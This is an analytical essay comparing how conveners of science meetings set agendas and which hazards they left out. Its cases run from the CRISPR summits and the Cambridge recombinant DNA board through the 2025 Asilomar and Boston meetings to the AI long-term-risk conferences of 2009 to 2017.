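Victoria Gray, one of the first patients to receive the CRISPR treatment for sickle cell disease, told the summit about decades of pain, a long hospital stay after which she could not feed herself, and a son who thought she would die. By 2023 she had a full-time job. About 1,000 babies are born with the disease every day, most of them in Africa, and many die before age five. Yet Jennifer Doudna put the price of treatment at more than $2 million per patient. Gautam Dongre, whose two children have the disease,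 said that many Indian patients could not even get hydroxyurea, an older drug that reduces the symptoms.

Earlier meetings had given these patients little attention. The Washington summit had only one session on somatic therapy, and Greely thought the Napa article had played down somatic therapy because it was not controversial enough. Another summit on human gene editing that spent most of its time on a banned procedure would have been hard to defend to Gray or Dongre.

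This is a good argument for the first two days of the programme, but it does not explain the third. The organisers had already set aside time that day for heritable editing, and they gave most of it to laboratory methods. They could have moved an hour from gametes to the "compelling reasons" session without taking time from people with sickle cell disease.

According to two critical accounts, moderators also kept heritable uses out of the earlier discussions. Bartram writes that moderators repeatedly asked the audience to stick to somatic uses, and the Center for Genetics and Society writes that they overlooked or deflected questions about heritable ones. The official proceedings neither confirm nor contradict this. Bartram's organisation and the Center belonged to the same campaign coalition, so their accounts are not fully independent.

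The Center also had its own grievance, because the organisers had dropped its associate director, Katie Hasson, from a panel on policy for heritable editing. She learned of this 48 hours before the programme was published. But the organisers had also dropped half of the other 74 speakers, and the replacements included two people known for challenging scientists, Sheila Jasanoff and the Indian women's health campaigner Sarojini Nadimpally.

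### Was anyone there for disability rights?

The Center's strongest complaint was that the London programme included "no voices representing disability rights or communities". None of the roughly 60 speaker biographies in the official programme mentions a post in a disability-rights organisation, so the complaint is correct on that point.

The words "or communities" are an overstatement. Melissa Creary of the University of Michigan and Arafa Said, who founded a patients' group in Tanzania, both live with sickle cell disease, which can be severely disabling. Kelly Ormond, a genetic counsellor who studies the relationship between genetics and disability, told the summit that blind people's views on gene editing depend partly on whether they were born blind. She also reported fears that people with conditions such as Down syndrome would get less support if genetic treatments became common. The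 Center wrote that disabled people's views made up one slide in one talk, which may well have been Ormond's.

Patients' groups can't fully stand in for disability-rights groups, because they often want different things. A sickle cell patient asks for a treatment and can refuse it, while a disability-rights campaigner may ask why a condition should be edited out of future generations at all, and what happens to the people who still have it. The campaigner's questions are mostly about heritable editing, and they were missing from the session where they would have fitted best.

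The organisers almost certainly knew about the difference. In its 2015 statement, the Washington committee listed "people with disabilities" separately from patients and their families among the groups that should join a future forum. Ruha Benjamin, a sociologist who spoke in the renamed equity session that year, published her argument in 2016 as a "disability justice approach" to genetic engineering. In late 2021 the Center for Genetics and Society wrote to the London committee asking for more civil society speakers. The Center's *A Further Note on the Upcoming Human Genome Editing Summit* quotes Lovell-Badge's reply that the summit would include "an even wider range of civil society perspectives". The pandemic then delayed the summit, which gave the organisers another year to find a speaker.

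The omission therefore meets the first three conditions for a dropped risk but so far not the fourth, because the organisers did not approve heritable editing and no regulator has relied on their silence about disability. If a country legalises heritable editing for "serious disease", the diseases it counts as serious will show whether the omission mattered.

### Companies and moratorium calls since 2025

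Private money has since made the question more pressing. In 2025 two American start-ups, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, announced plans to develop embryo editing to prevent inherited disease. Preventive said it had raised about $30 million. Such research is different from starting a pregnancy, but investors who put up that much probably expect the technique to be allowed eventually.

Some of the loudest opposition came from inside the gene-therapy field. In May 2025 the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy, the International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy and an industry group, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium on heritable editing. They have their own interest in a moratorium, because a scandal over edited babies could damage public trust in the somatic treatments that their members sell. Their request was also clearer than that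 of any of the three summits. The phrase "at this time" sets no end date, so a committee can revise its position whenever it next meets, whereas anyone who wanted to end a ten-year ban early would at least have to explain why.

A related procedure has already spread with much less discussion at the summits. In mitochondrial transfer, or "three-person IVF", doctors move the nucleus of a woman's egg into a donor's egg so that the child does not inherit a disease carried in the mother's mitochondria. Mitochondria have a little DNA of their own, and a daughter can pass the donor's on to her children. The Napa group left the procedure out because it doesn't use CRISPR, raises different issues and was already before British and American regulators. Britain's Parliament had just approved it under a licensing system that Greely admired.

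In November 2026 Emma McDonald Kennedy described, on the Center for Genetics and Society's website, a STAT investigation that found that clinics in countries that do not regulate three-person IVF routinely offer it to foreign patients. She added that clinics have long promoted it, without evidence, for purposes beyond mitochondrial disease. The London organisers had warned in 2023 about clinics selling unproven interventions "in the guise of therapies". In Napa it had been reasonable to leave the procedure to British and American regulators, but those regulators had no authority over clinics elsewhere.

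## What changed when other people set the agenda

Scientists convened the 1975 conference, and their academies convened the first three summits on germline editing, so those meetings can't show which hazards other conveners would have listed. By contrast, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held hearings on recombinant DNA in 1976 and then appointed a board of residents to investigate it. In 2025 the organisers of two conferences on biotechnology deliberately invited a much wider range of people than their predecessors had.

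### A city council and a laboratory

The argument in Cambridge began among biologists. Harvard wanted to build a recombinant DNA laboratory at P3, the second-highest of the NIH's four physical containment levels. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how the university announced a public meeting in a newspaper's classified pages, called the project a renovation and did not mention recombinant DNA. Few people came. But several Harvard biologists, including Ruth Hubbard, objected to the laboratory, and in June 1976 a local weekly ran a cover story on the dispute, which one of the mayor's secretaries noticed.

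The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, was not a neutral convener, because he had fought Harvard for years. He once proposed paving over Harvard Yard because commuters were taking up the city's parking. But he also had a serious reason to worry about the laboratory. His voters lived in East Cambridge, an industrial district with homes close to workplaces, and he suspected that his father had died of a disease caught at work.

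The Cambridge council held its first hearing on 23 June 1976, the day the NIH published its guidelines (Leber 2025, *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape*). The two are useful to compare because the council and the NIH's advisers were judging the same technique at almost the same time.

The advisers had asked how strong the barriers around each type of experiment should be, but people in Cambridge asked about the neighbourhood. Vellucci wanted to know whether a P4 laboratory in an unpopulated area would be safer than a P3 laboratory in one of the country's most crowded cities. When a Harvard biochemist assured him the work was safe, he recalled finding millions of dead fish in the Charles River as a boy, and pointed out that the sewers overflowed into the river. Science for the People warned that the laboratory's exhaust would blow towards a daycare centre. The NIH asked for insect control at every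 level of containment, but a Harvard biologist said at a debate that autumn that the building was "absolutely infested with little red Egyptian ants" (The Harvard Crimson, 1976).

Nearly all of these concerns involve an organism escaping, the hazard that participants at Asilomar had discussed most. The people of Cambridge added the question of where an escaped organism would go. National guidelines can't easily cover a leaking sewer or a colony of ants, because each is specific to one street or building, and the people who know about it usually live or work there.

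Some critics thought the hearings were less independent than they looked. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976) complained that Harvard's representatives had arranged the list of speakers on both sides. If so, they didn't keep Harvard's opponents out, since the speakers included Hubbard and Jonathan King of MIT, two prominent critics of the research.

### The citizens' review board

After a second hearing on 7 July, the council voted to pause the research and set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. Sources disagree about the pause's scope and length. Scheffler writes that it covered all recombinant DNA work for three months, while Leber says six. But Science for the People complained at the time that it covered only P3 and P4 experiments, and Time's *Doomsday* (1977) mentions only P3. The accounts from the time are probably right about the scope, and the pause had lasted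 roughly six months when the board reported.

According to the Harvard Crimson, the city appointed nine residents, including the health commissioner, another doctor, a structural engineer, a former mayor, a former councillor, a nun who worked for a hospital's board, and Sheldon Krimsky of Tufts University, who later wrote a history of the controversy. None was a research scientist. The commissioner was supposed to be chairman, but by January the board had eight members and the former mayor, Daniel Hayes, was in charge.

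For five months the members questioned experts on both sides. According to Scheffler, they required the research to be safe for the city "beyond all reasonable doubt". This put the burden of proof on the researchers, as Greenpeace later tried to do with the makers of chlorine. The members can't have applied the standard literally, because they let the research go ahead and nobody could have proved in 1976 that it was that safe.

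In January 1977 the board recommended allowing P3 experiments under the NIH guidelines with extra conditions. The most important was probably that every P3 experiment should use a strain of *E. coli* that rarely survives outside a laboratory, as Dalton explains in *DNA, Eventually*. The board also wanted laboratories to monitor their researchers' health. In February the council turned these recommendations into an ordinance, which banned P4 experiments and created a city committee to oversee the universities' safety committees.

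These additions were modest. Time described the rules as "only slightly more strict than the NIH guidelines", and Hayes said that the requirement for weakened bacteria came from a University of Michigan study. But the rules did have some effect. David Baltimore wrote "We need to be cloning now" and complained to the MIT provost that the city forbade research that the NIH allowed.

A board with no research scientists on it came to nearly the same conclusion as the experts. The experts may have been about right, or laypeople who spend five months listening to specialists may come to see the problem as specialists do. The board seems to have understood the arguments, since George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, who supported it, both praised the board.

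The board had also been given a narrow question. The council had asked about public health, so the members wrote that the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering were "beyond the scope of our charge". Those issues presumably included altering people, which the Asilomar conference had also left out, but the board at least told its readers that it hadn't considered them.

Weapons also still got little attention. In May 1977 Jeremy Stone, director of the Federation of American Scientists, told a House subcommittee that he expected deliberate misuse of recombinant DNA, by armies or by mentally disturbed people, to matter more than accidents. Accidents had nevertheless received most of the publicity, he said in the testimony, which was printed in the *F.A.S. Public Interest Report* (1977). He blamed sensational journalism and people's tendency to discuss problems they can solve. By then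 a city council, a citizens' board and Congress had all taken up recombinant DNA, so molecular biologists were not the only ones preoccupied with accidents.

### What the city did about companies

Cambridge did more than Asilomar about commerce, the strongest candidate for a risk that the conference dropped, because a city could bind private companies under its public-health powers. In 1980 Biogen, a new biotechnology company, asked to open a laboratory in Cambridge. The review board reconvened and learned through its questions that wooden sewer pipes more than a century old served many of the surrounding buildings and leaked into basements. Biogen promised to sterilise its waste before it reached the sewer. In 1981 the council passed a new ordinance with a separate approval process for large-scale work.

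The arrangement was fragile. Biogen's first enquiry revealed that the council had accidentally repealed the original rules in 1978. In 1982 a Biogen technician poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink, and the company's president then took water samples from the drains. Still, by 2024 ninety communities around Boston had their own rules. Scheffler argues that companies came to prefer towns with strict rules because they knew what to expect there.

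A local convener can also lose interest in a hazard. By 1982 Cambridge needed jobs and tax revenue, and no residents came to object when Biogen applied to expand. The head of another company, Genetics Institute, recalled that Vellucci privately promised to "roast" him at the public hearing but said he wanted the company in the city.

Leber thinks historians have made too much of Cambridge. An archive at MIT documented the dispute unusually well, and participants such as Krimsky wrote much of its history. This matters for a comparison of conveners because a town that held uneventful hearings and accepted the NIH rules unchanged would be much harder to find.

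### Kennedy and Congress

Senator Edward Kennedy, who had accused the scientists of making public policy in private, wanted Congress to take up the subject. Time reports that he held his first hearings two months after Asilomar. In July 1976 he and Senator Jacob Javits wrote to the president about applying the NIH guidelines to other federal agencies and private companies. Kennedy also congratulated the NIH's director on consulting people from outside medical research, so he was not simply hostile to the scientists.

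Kennedy later sponsored a bill for a federal commission to oversee biology, much as similar bodies oversaw atomic energy. It died in a House committee, partly because two of the chairmen involved disliked each other, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015). Leber counts more than a dozen bills in Congress between 1976 and 1978, none of which led to an agreement. New York's legislature passed a restrictive bill, but the governor vetoed it after biologists, including Norton Zinder of Berg's 1974 committee, lobbied against it.

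Susan Wright, whom Scheffler cites, called the failure to regulate private companies a "non-decision". Members of Congress openly argued over the proposals, so it wasn't a non-decision in Bachrach and Baratz's sense. But for a company in a town without its own rules, the result was the same as if nobody had raised the matter.

### The Boston summit of May 2025

The Global Observatory for Genome Editing held a fourth international summit on human genome editing in Boston on 21–23 May 2025. Its founders include Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha, whose essay *CRISPR Democracy* had criticised Asilomar for narrowing the public debate.

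The speakers came from law, religion, medicine, public health, disability studies, journalism, the arts and genome editing itself, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Fourth International Summit on Genome Editing Emphasizes Ethical and Societal Concerns*. Scientists gave a minority of the presentations, and the organisers spread them across panels with people from other fields. One panel asked whose visions guide the governance of genome editing "and whose are left out". The Center's associate director, Katie Hasson, spoke on that panel, two years after the London organisers dropped her from their programme. The Center also ran a side event on excluded voices.

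The Center therefore had reason to like the Boston summit, and it exaggerates how much that summit differed from the earlier ones. It writes that all three earlier summits gave "limited attention to ethical and societal concerns", but in Washington in 2015 the organisers gave those subjects slightly more time than the science. The description fits the day on heritable editing in London much better.

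The hazards raised in Boston were not new either, but they received more attention there. Most speakers who discussed heritable editing talked about its social and eugenic consequences, and the Washington organisers had already listed enhancement for the rich and coercion by governments among their concerns. In London, the case for and against heritable editing got part of one slot, whereas such questions ran through most of the Boston programme.

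The Boston programme may have had a gap too. By the Center's account, few speakers seem to have argued for editing embryos, as Palacios-González had in London. A parent who wants the technique to become available might have found the programme as one-sided as a disability-rights campaigner found London's.

At the end the organising committee called for a "Charter on Emerging Technologies and Human Dignity". It suggested basing the charter on the common good and using it to widen the range of questions discussed and to rethink the limits on research. The charter still has to be written, and a regulator could not decide from those principles alone whether to license a particular experiment.

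### The Spirit of Asilomar

Three months before the Boston summit, about 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference. Rice University, Stanford University and the Science History Institute organised the meeting, called "The Spirit of Asilomar". The Science History Institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference* accurately describes the participants as "a broader group" than in 1975. In *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, Cernea Clark (2025) reports that the guests ranged from undergraduates to Nobel laureates and included 60 "next-generation leaders". Cobb, who took part, also met Indigenous people who wanted control over the use of their regions' genetic resources, and campaigners for and against genetically modified crops.

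The organisers divided the discussions into five themes: pathogens and biological weapons, AI in biotechnology, synthetic cells, the release of engineered organisms, and the public's role in the future of biotechnology. Two of the hazards that the 1975 conference had neglected each had their own theme.

| Hazard missing in 1975 | What happened to it in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Biological weapons | A theme, and a published text condemning them |
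| Deliberate release | A theme, and a published text on assessing the risks |
| Commerce | Debate about who benefits, but little direct criticism of the industry |
| Altering people | No debate, according to Cobb |

The work on deliberate release was the most practical. Participants spent several hours on how to measure the environmental risks of engineered organisms. One asked whether the Environmental Protection Agency already had a framework for this and was told it did not. One proposal was for "environmental safety levels" modelled on those used in laboratories, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*.

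The meeting also discussed hazards that nobody could have raised in 1975. One was "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from molecules with the opposite handedness to natural ones, which might evade immune defences. Another was the misuse of AI models trained on genetic data. When developers trained one such model, Evo 2, they left out the sequences of viruses that infect humans, but within a month of its publication a user had added such data and shared the result online.

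Yet Cobb heard no debate about editing human embryos, about gene drives or about "gain-of-function" research, in which virologists study how dangerous a natural virus might become. He writes that the organisers did not want these gaps. They had highlighted gain-of-function research and invited critics of gene drives. He thinks "discussions sometimes have their own logic".

This explanation fits two of the three well. Gene drives had become less exciting, partly because malaria vaccines had arrived, and Cobb suspects that gain-of-function research got lost because the meeting concentrated on technologies with commercial uses. The explanation fits human genetic engineering less well, because Cobb gives no sign that the organisers tried to get people to discuss it. Stevens and Newman (2025) had complained in *Asilomar déjà vu?* before the meeting that it was not on the agenda. The organisers'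 theme on release covered engineered organisms in bodies as well as in ecosystems, so a determined participant could probably have raised the subject, but the published themes gave nobody a reason to prepare for it.

Cobb is also only one witness. The sessions ran in parallel, he spent much of his time on biological weapons, and he admits no one person could have followed everything. People may well have argued about gene drives in sessions he didn't attend.

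### Money, press rules and absent critics

Stevens and Newman, who belong to a group that campaigns against the genetic engineering of humans, distrusted the meeting's funding, which came partly from the drug company Amgen and from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder that promotes the growth of biotechnology. The organisers said that funders had no direct influence on the meeting's design or aims. In reply, Stevens and Newman cited Krimsky's observation that scientists rarely think they are open to the influences that affect public officials.

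Cobb noticed that few if any participants directly criticised the industry's focus on profit, as someone worried about the funding would have predicted. But he adds that even those who sketched alternative economic models accepted a need for private money. If he is right, the lack of criticism may have had more to do with what participants believed than with who paid for the conference centre.

The press rules were looser than in 1975, when journalists had to promise to file nothing until the meeting ended. In 2025 they had to register, the organisers encouraged them to wait, and any working discussion could go off the record. Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025), a report from National Public Radio, came out during the week of the meeting. For anyone who wants to know why a subject dropped out, the off-the-record rule is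 a more serious problem than the request to wait, though it may have helped people speak frankly.

Stevens and Newman's complaint about the guest list is harder to dismiss. They write that the organisers refused at least one critic, a practising scientist, but they don't name the critic or give a reason. They also saw no sign that the researchers and journalists who had challenged the official account of COVID-19's origin would be there. Cobb thinks those challengers are wrong about the virus, but their absence could help explain why one of biology's angriest disputes caused no argument at Asilomar.

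They predicted that the organisers' questions about mirror life would steer discussion towards how such research should proceed. This was at least partly wrong, as some participants published a text rejecting the idea that mirror life is inevitable. Not all critics were reassured. The subtitle of Kosmehl's (2025) critique, *The new "Spirit of Asilomar"*, is "Move fast, don't ask questions".

### Many texts or one decision

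The 2025 meeting produced no joint statement. The participants soon realised that they could not agree on a document for each theme, so they wrote nearly 30 separate texts and revised them over the next three months. They called these texts "entreaties" so that people could endorse one without agreeing with every word. An entreaty needed the support of 10% of the participants, or about 30 people, to pass, and 27 entreaties did.

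That threshold protects minorities very well. Thirty people who cared about gene drives could have published a text on them even if the other 270 thought the subject a waste of time. But it also means that readers can't take an entreaty as the view of the meeting. Participants could endorse as many texts as they liked, and all 27 could have passed with 30 endorsements each. That is 810 in total, or 2.7 per person, so the average participant could have supported only a tenth of the texts.

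Some entreaties avoided a decision. Two covered using biotechnology in conservation, including attempts to revive extinct animals, and both set out the opposing arguments and expressed hope that the two sides would work together. Jonathan Silberg, a Rice University biologist who worked on deliberate release, admitted that some participants were frustrated not to get further, but thought of the meeting as "the first leg of a relay race".

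A diverse group can reach a decision. In Cambridge, a nun, an engineer and a former mayor were among eight people who agreed on rules that became law within weeks. They had five months to answer one question, and a council that could enforce the answer. The 2025 meeting had 300 people, four days and five themes, and nobody was waiting to act on the result. The breadth of the question seems to matter more than the diversity of the group. A convener who wants both a decision and a wide range of hazards could invite people from many backgrounds to answer one narrow question, and ask them to record what they were leaving out.

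Decisions may also have become harder for reasons unrelated to how meetings are run. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told National Public Radio that in 1975 only a tiny number of people did this kind of work, so they could keep it more or less under control. The tools are now cheap and widespread, so even a unanimous vote at Asilomar in 2025 would have bound a much smaller share of the people doing this work than in 1975.

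### Why these cases cannot prove cause

In all three cases, the hazards discussed, or at least the emphasis, changed when the convener did, but too much else changed at the same time to show that the convener was the cause. The 2025 meetings took place half a century after the first Asilomar conference, and any group of biologists who met that year would have talked about AI and deliberate release, whoever had invited them. The Boston and London meetings were only two years apart, but they differed in subject, speakers and purpose.

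Cambridge and the NIH are the closest to a fair comparison, because they considered the same technique in the same year. But the NIH was writing rules for the whole country, while the council was worried about one city. A panel of molecular biologists might also have asked about the sewers if their job had been to protect Cambridge.

Concern about a neglected hazard could also have helped produce the new agenda. Hubbard and Wald were already alarmed about the laboratory when they spoke to Vellucci, and Leber writes that Vellucci called for a hearing after those conversations. The founders of the Global Observatory had spent years arguing that the earlier meetings addressed the wrong questions. In both cases, people who cared about a hazard found or created a convener who would take it up.

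The organisers of a conference with parallel sessions could test this with fairly little effort. They would give two rooms the same question and background papers, fill one with specialists and the other with a mixture of people, and compare the hazards each group listed before the groups spoke to each other.

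## How AI researchers put long-term risk on the agenda, 2009 to 2017

In AI, too, people who worried about a neglected hazard founded their own organization to bring experts together. In 2009, a panel of leading AI researchers considered the long-term dangers of AI and mostly doubted them. By January 2015, a new non-profit, the Future of Life Institute, had brought researchers together to discuss how to avoid those dangers. One attendee then gave $10 million for research on the subject.

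Three invitation-only meetings mark the change. Their organisers describe them on the panel's page at the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) and in Conn's *Beneficial AI 2017* (2017).

| | Asilomar, February 2009 | Puerto Rico, January 2015 | Asilomar, January 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convener | AAAI's president | Future of Life Institute | Future of Life Institute |
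| Money | AAAI's own study; no outside funder named | Skype founder Jaan Tallinn, the institute, a Cambridge research centre | Tallinn, Elon Musk, investor Alexander Tamas, Open Philanthropy, a brain-research centre |
| Guests | 19, nearly all AI researchers | About 80, from AI, economics, law and philosophy | 157, from the same fields plus more company heads |
| Press and attribution | Report names no speakers; public briefing in July | No press; nobody's words shared without permission | Talks published only if the speaker agreed |
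| Question | How might AI change society, and are fears of it justified? | Which research would bring AI's benefits and avoid its pitfalls? | What vision of AI do researchers share, if any? |
| Output | Interim report | Open letter and research priorities | 23 principles |

### The sceptical panel of 2009

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft commissioned the 2009 study as AAAI's president and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. The panel's 25 members conferred for several months by email and phone before 19 of them met at Asilomar. Most were academics. When the panel briefed a conference in Pasadena that July, seven of the eight people on the programme worked at universities, according to IJCAI (2009), the conference's organiser.

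Loss of control was on the agenda from the start. AAAI asked the panel to review and respond to concerns that people might lose control of intelligent machines. It cited the statistician I. J. Good, who had described an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design ever more intelligent machines. It also cited the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who expected something similar.

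*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported "overall skepticism" among panelists about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control. The group that studied these questions suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were and turning attention back to "actionable, shorter-term challenges". Panelists agreed that more research on checking the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, and some wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion.

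This was a decision in Bachrach and Baratz's sense, since it left a text that anyone could dispute. The group wanted to share the reasons for scientists' "overall comfort", but Horvitz and Selman's interim report gave hardly any of those reasons and no probabilities, which left critics little to argue with. AAAI's page on the panel links to the interim report, slides and a newspaper article, but not to a final report.

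The panel's framing may have mattered more than its scepticism. It treated long-term risk largely as a problem of public perception, which scientists could solve by explaining their work. If public fears come mainly from films about robots, the remedy is outreach, and few researchers would feel a need to study the risk itself.

The other two groups covered nearer-term problems. One discussed privacy, systems that can explain their reasoning, and criminals or hostile governments who might use AI to write better malware. The other discussed legal liability, machines that advise on medical treatment or weapons targeting, and robots that display feelings they do not have. Its members saw value in involving ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars, and the panel had very few of them.

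### Puerto Rico, January 2015

Horvitz and Selman both joined the eleven-member scientific committee for the Puerto Rico conference. So did the three founders of DeepMind, an AI company that Google had bought a year earlier, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who had co-founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014, was on the committee and was also a local organiser.

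The guests were more varied than the 2009 panel. The Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) prints about 75 biographies. Eleven of these people worked for Google or DeepMind. About 20 belonged to four small institutes concerned with existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future: the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, and the Future of Life Institute itself. Several were economists and a few were lawyers, including a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. No biography lists a current post at a trade union or civil-rights organisation.

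The organisers kept the press out and, according to the LessWrong post *Slides online from The Future of AI*, did not announce the conference until it was over. In 1975 journalists had sat in the room and waited to publish. The 2015 organisers wanted candid discussion, and a professor may well have found it easier to speculate about superhuman machines without a reporter present. But outsiders could not object to the agenda beforehand, as critics of the Bletchley summit later did.

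The programme had four themed sessions of three hours each. The first was about how to gain AI's economic benefits without harming workers, the second about when and how human-level AI might arrive, and the third about whether an intelligence explosion was "science or fiction" and what anyone could do about it now. The fourth, on the morning of departure, covered law and ethics. Long-term AI therefore got half of the themed time, whereas in 2009 one of three groups had covered it. Vinge, whose ideas the earlier panel had reviewed, now sat on the panel about the intelligence explosion.

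The new guests explain part of the change in mood, since only five of the 19 researchers from the 2009 meeting appear among those in Puerto Rico. But some people had also changed their minds, or at least thought their colleagues had. Selman had co-written the 2009 panel's sceptical report. In *Intelligence Explosion*, his slides for the conference, he recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency and had found warnings from outside the field too alarmist. Five years later, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently because progress seemed to be speeding up. His main example was that machine perception had started to work.

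The institute's open letter that month was mild. The signatories wrote that AI was making steady progress and called for research to make it beneficial as well as more capable. The letter did not mention superintelligence, which probably made it easier for cautious researchers to sign.

The research-priorities document that accompanied it went further. Most of it dealt with near-term matters such as employment, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, privacy, and software that people can verify and control, but the final part covered systems that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks. The document acknowledged that researchers disagreed widely about the chance of building such systems, but argued that few would confidently call it negligible, and that this was reason enough to start work on safety.

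This argument changed the test a long-term risk had to pass. The 2009 panel had concluded that an intelligence explosion was unlikely, but the 2015 authors asked only whether anyone could rule out very capable AI. A person could therefore share the panel's doubts and still accept the need for research. One weakness is that many unlikely disasters have a chance nobody can call negligible, and the argument gives no basis for deciding how much money each one should get.

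The existential-risk institutes contributed to the document. The Future of Humanity Institute (2015) lists one of its staff as the conference's organiser and "technical agenda author", and links to the priorities.

### The first AI safety grants

Within two weeks, Elon Musk, who had spoken in the session on the intelligence explosion, promised $10 million. He said he was responding to the letter: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". CSER (2015), the Cambridge centre which Musk advised and which had helped pay for the conference, announced that most of the money would go to technical AI research and the rest to fields such as economics, law and ethics.

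The Future of Life Institute then called for proposals and received nearly 300. In July 2015 it selected 37 teams to share about $7 million, according to its *$11M AI safety research program launched*. Musk provided about $6 million of this, and Open Philanthropy, which had recently made AI risk a priority, provided the rest. The institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* lists the first round at $6.5 million instead.

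By far the largest award the institute announced was $1.5 million, more than a fifth of the total, for a research centre run by the Oxford and Cambridge existential-risk institutes. The Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* reports a $136,000 award for a study of how to keep AI weapons under "meaningful human control". A meeting on AI and the future of work got $69,000.

The grantees presented their work at a two-day workshop just before the 2017 conference. Conn's programme shows how the organisers grouped the talks, which covered 26 of the 37 projects.

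| Workshop heading | Talks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Value learning | 5 | Inferring what people want from choices that are often irrational |
| Verification, safe self-modification and complexity | 6 | Reasoning methods with guarantees against wildly wrong answers |
| Control and uncertainty | 7 | Systems that notice an unfamiliar situation and ask for help |
| Governance and ethics | 5 | Legal liability for harm by autonomous systems |
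| Education | 2 | Training in reasoning for AI researchers |
| No heading | 1 | Which safety projects to fund first |

The three technical headings account for 18 of the 26 talks, which fits the plan to spend most of the money on technical research. Much of this work could be used long before anyone builds a superintelligence. For example, a self-driving car is safer today if it recognises situations it can't handle. Thomas Dietterich, who led the project on unfamiliar situations, was AAAI's president at the time. Krakovna (2017), in *Highlights from Asilomar workshop on Beneficial AI*, used a similar grouping: value learning, robust self-modification, anomaly detection, and governance and policy.

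The funder and applicants had close ties. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) discloses many friendships, former jobs and trusteeships. For example, the head of one applicant organisation shared a house with two analysts at GiveWell, the charity evaluator that had helped create Open Philanthropy. Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy and later the head of the AI company Anthropic, sat on the review panel. He argued for advancing 11 proposals to the second round; ten advanced, and four of those won grants.

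Yet most of the 37 grants went to people outside the network. In a later review, Open Philanthropy counted eight grants to people or organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and two more to a rationality-training centre and its summer programme. Even if the review missed a few, the total would be under half. The network's share was larger by value, because of the $1.5 million centre.

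Open Philanthropy also became more worried that some applicants were relabelling work they would have done anyway. It noted that deep learning, the technique behind most recent progress, was somewhat under-represented. One possible reason was that the institute had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 stood a better chance, which may have put off leading laboratories.

### What the 1975 conference could teach

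Horvitz and Selman wrote in 2009 that they chose Asilomar for the AI researchers' meeting mainly because it was "a fabulous place for a reflective meeting", but also for its symbolism, as biologists had met there in 1975. They hoped to produce a report as clear as the one the biologists wrote. They otherwise rejected the comparison because the biologists had faced an urgent problem during a moratorium, while AI was progressing gradually, at a pace its own researchers found somewhat disappointing.

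Katja Grace (2015) examined the comparison much more closely in *The Asilomar Conference*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. She started from six features that made work on AI risk look unpromising: the danger was novel, few eminent scientists worried about it, the forecasts were complicated, the remedies were useful for little else, there was little feedback, and people were acting fifteen years or more in advance. She wanted to know whether the biologists had handled a problem with the same features.

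The case resembled AI only in part. Like the risks of AI, those of recombinant DNA were fairly novel and hard to assess, and offered little chance to learn from mistakes. But many eminent biologists were worried, and the conference dealt almost entirely with experiments that were already possible. David Baltimore told Grace that the participants had spent little time on dangers more than five years away. The two cases differed most on this point, so the conference was a poor precedent for early action on AI. Grace had reasons to hope for a better precedent, since she had attended the Puerto Rico conference and, according to *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace 2015), her own forecasting project won $49,310 in the same round of grants.

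She also found that one of the 1975 working groups warned in its report of military uses and recommended an international ban. At least a few participants had therefore put the excluded hazard in writing, but it was lost when the organisers combined the groups' work.

The AI meetings also took a wider scope. Berg and his colleagues had limited their question to dangers that their guests could assess and reduce at once. In Puerto Rico the organisers set aside a quarter of the themed time for a scenario that many AI researchers still considered science fiction. They could do this because no moratorium was in force and nobody had to vote on whether to resume work.

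### How the 23 principles passed

By January 2017 the subject had become respectable enough for the heads of major companies to attend a conference on it. Besides Musk, the guests included Larry Page and Eric Schmidt of Google, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Yann LeCun of Facebook. All seven members of the scientific committee had served on the 2015 committee. The conference again had sessions on the economy, human-level AI, superintelligence and law, in the same order as in 2015. Law and ethics again came on the last morning, but that session included people from outside industry and academia, among them Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch and Anthony Romero of the American Civil Liberties Union.

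The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) explains how the organisers wrote the principles:

1. They collected opinions from existing reports on AI and condensed them into a draft list.
2. They surveyed the guests before the conference and revised the list heavily.
3. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the principles, improved some, added others and sometimes wrote competing versions.
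4. The organisers asked all the guests how far they supported each version, and kept those with at least 90% support.

This procedure gave the guests much more control over the wording than the biologists had in 1975. But the organisers still wrote the first list, and the 90% threshold let a small minority block any principle. If all 157 guests had answered, 16 could have done so. At the 2025 Asilomar meeting, by contrast, support from 10% of participants was enough to publish a text.

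The institute's account does not identify any proposal that failed or include the versions that lost, so readers cannot tell whether the threshold removed a hazard or only clumsy sentences. Checking this would require a list of the rejected proposals and their levels of support, which the institute could have published without naming any voters.

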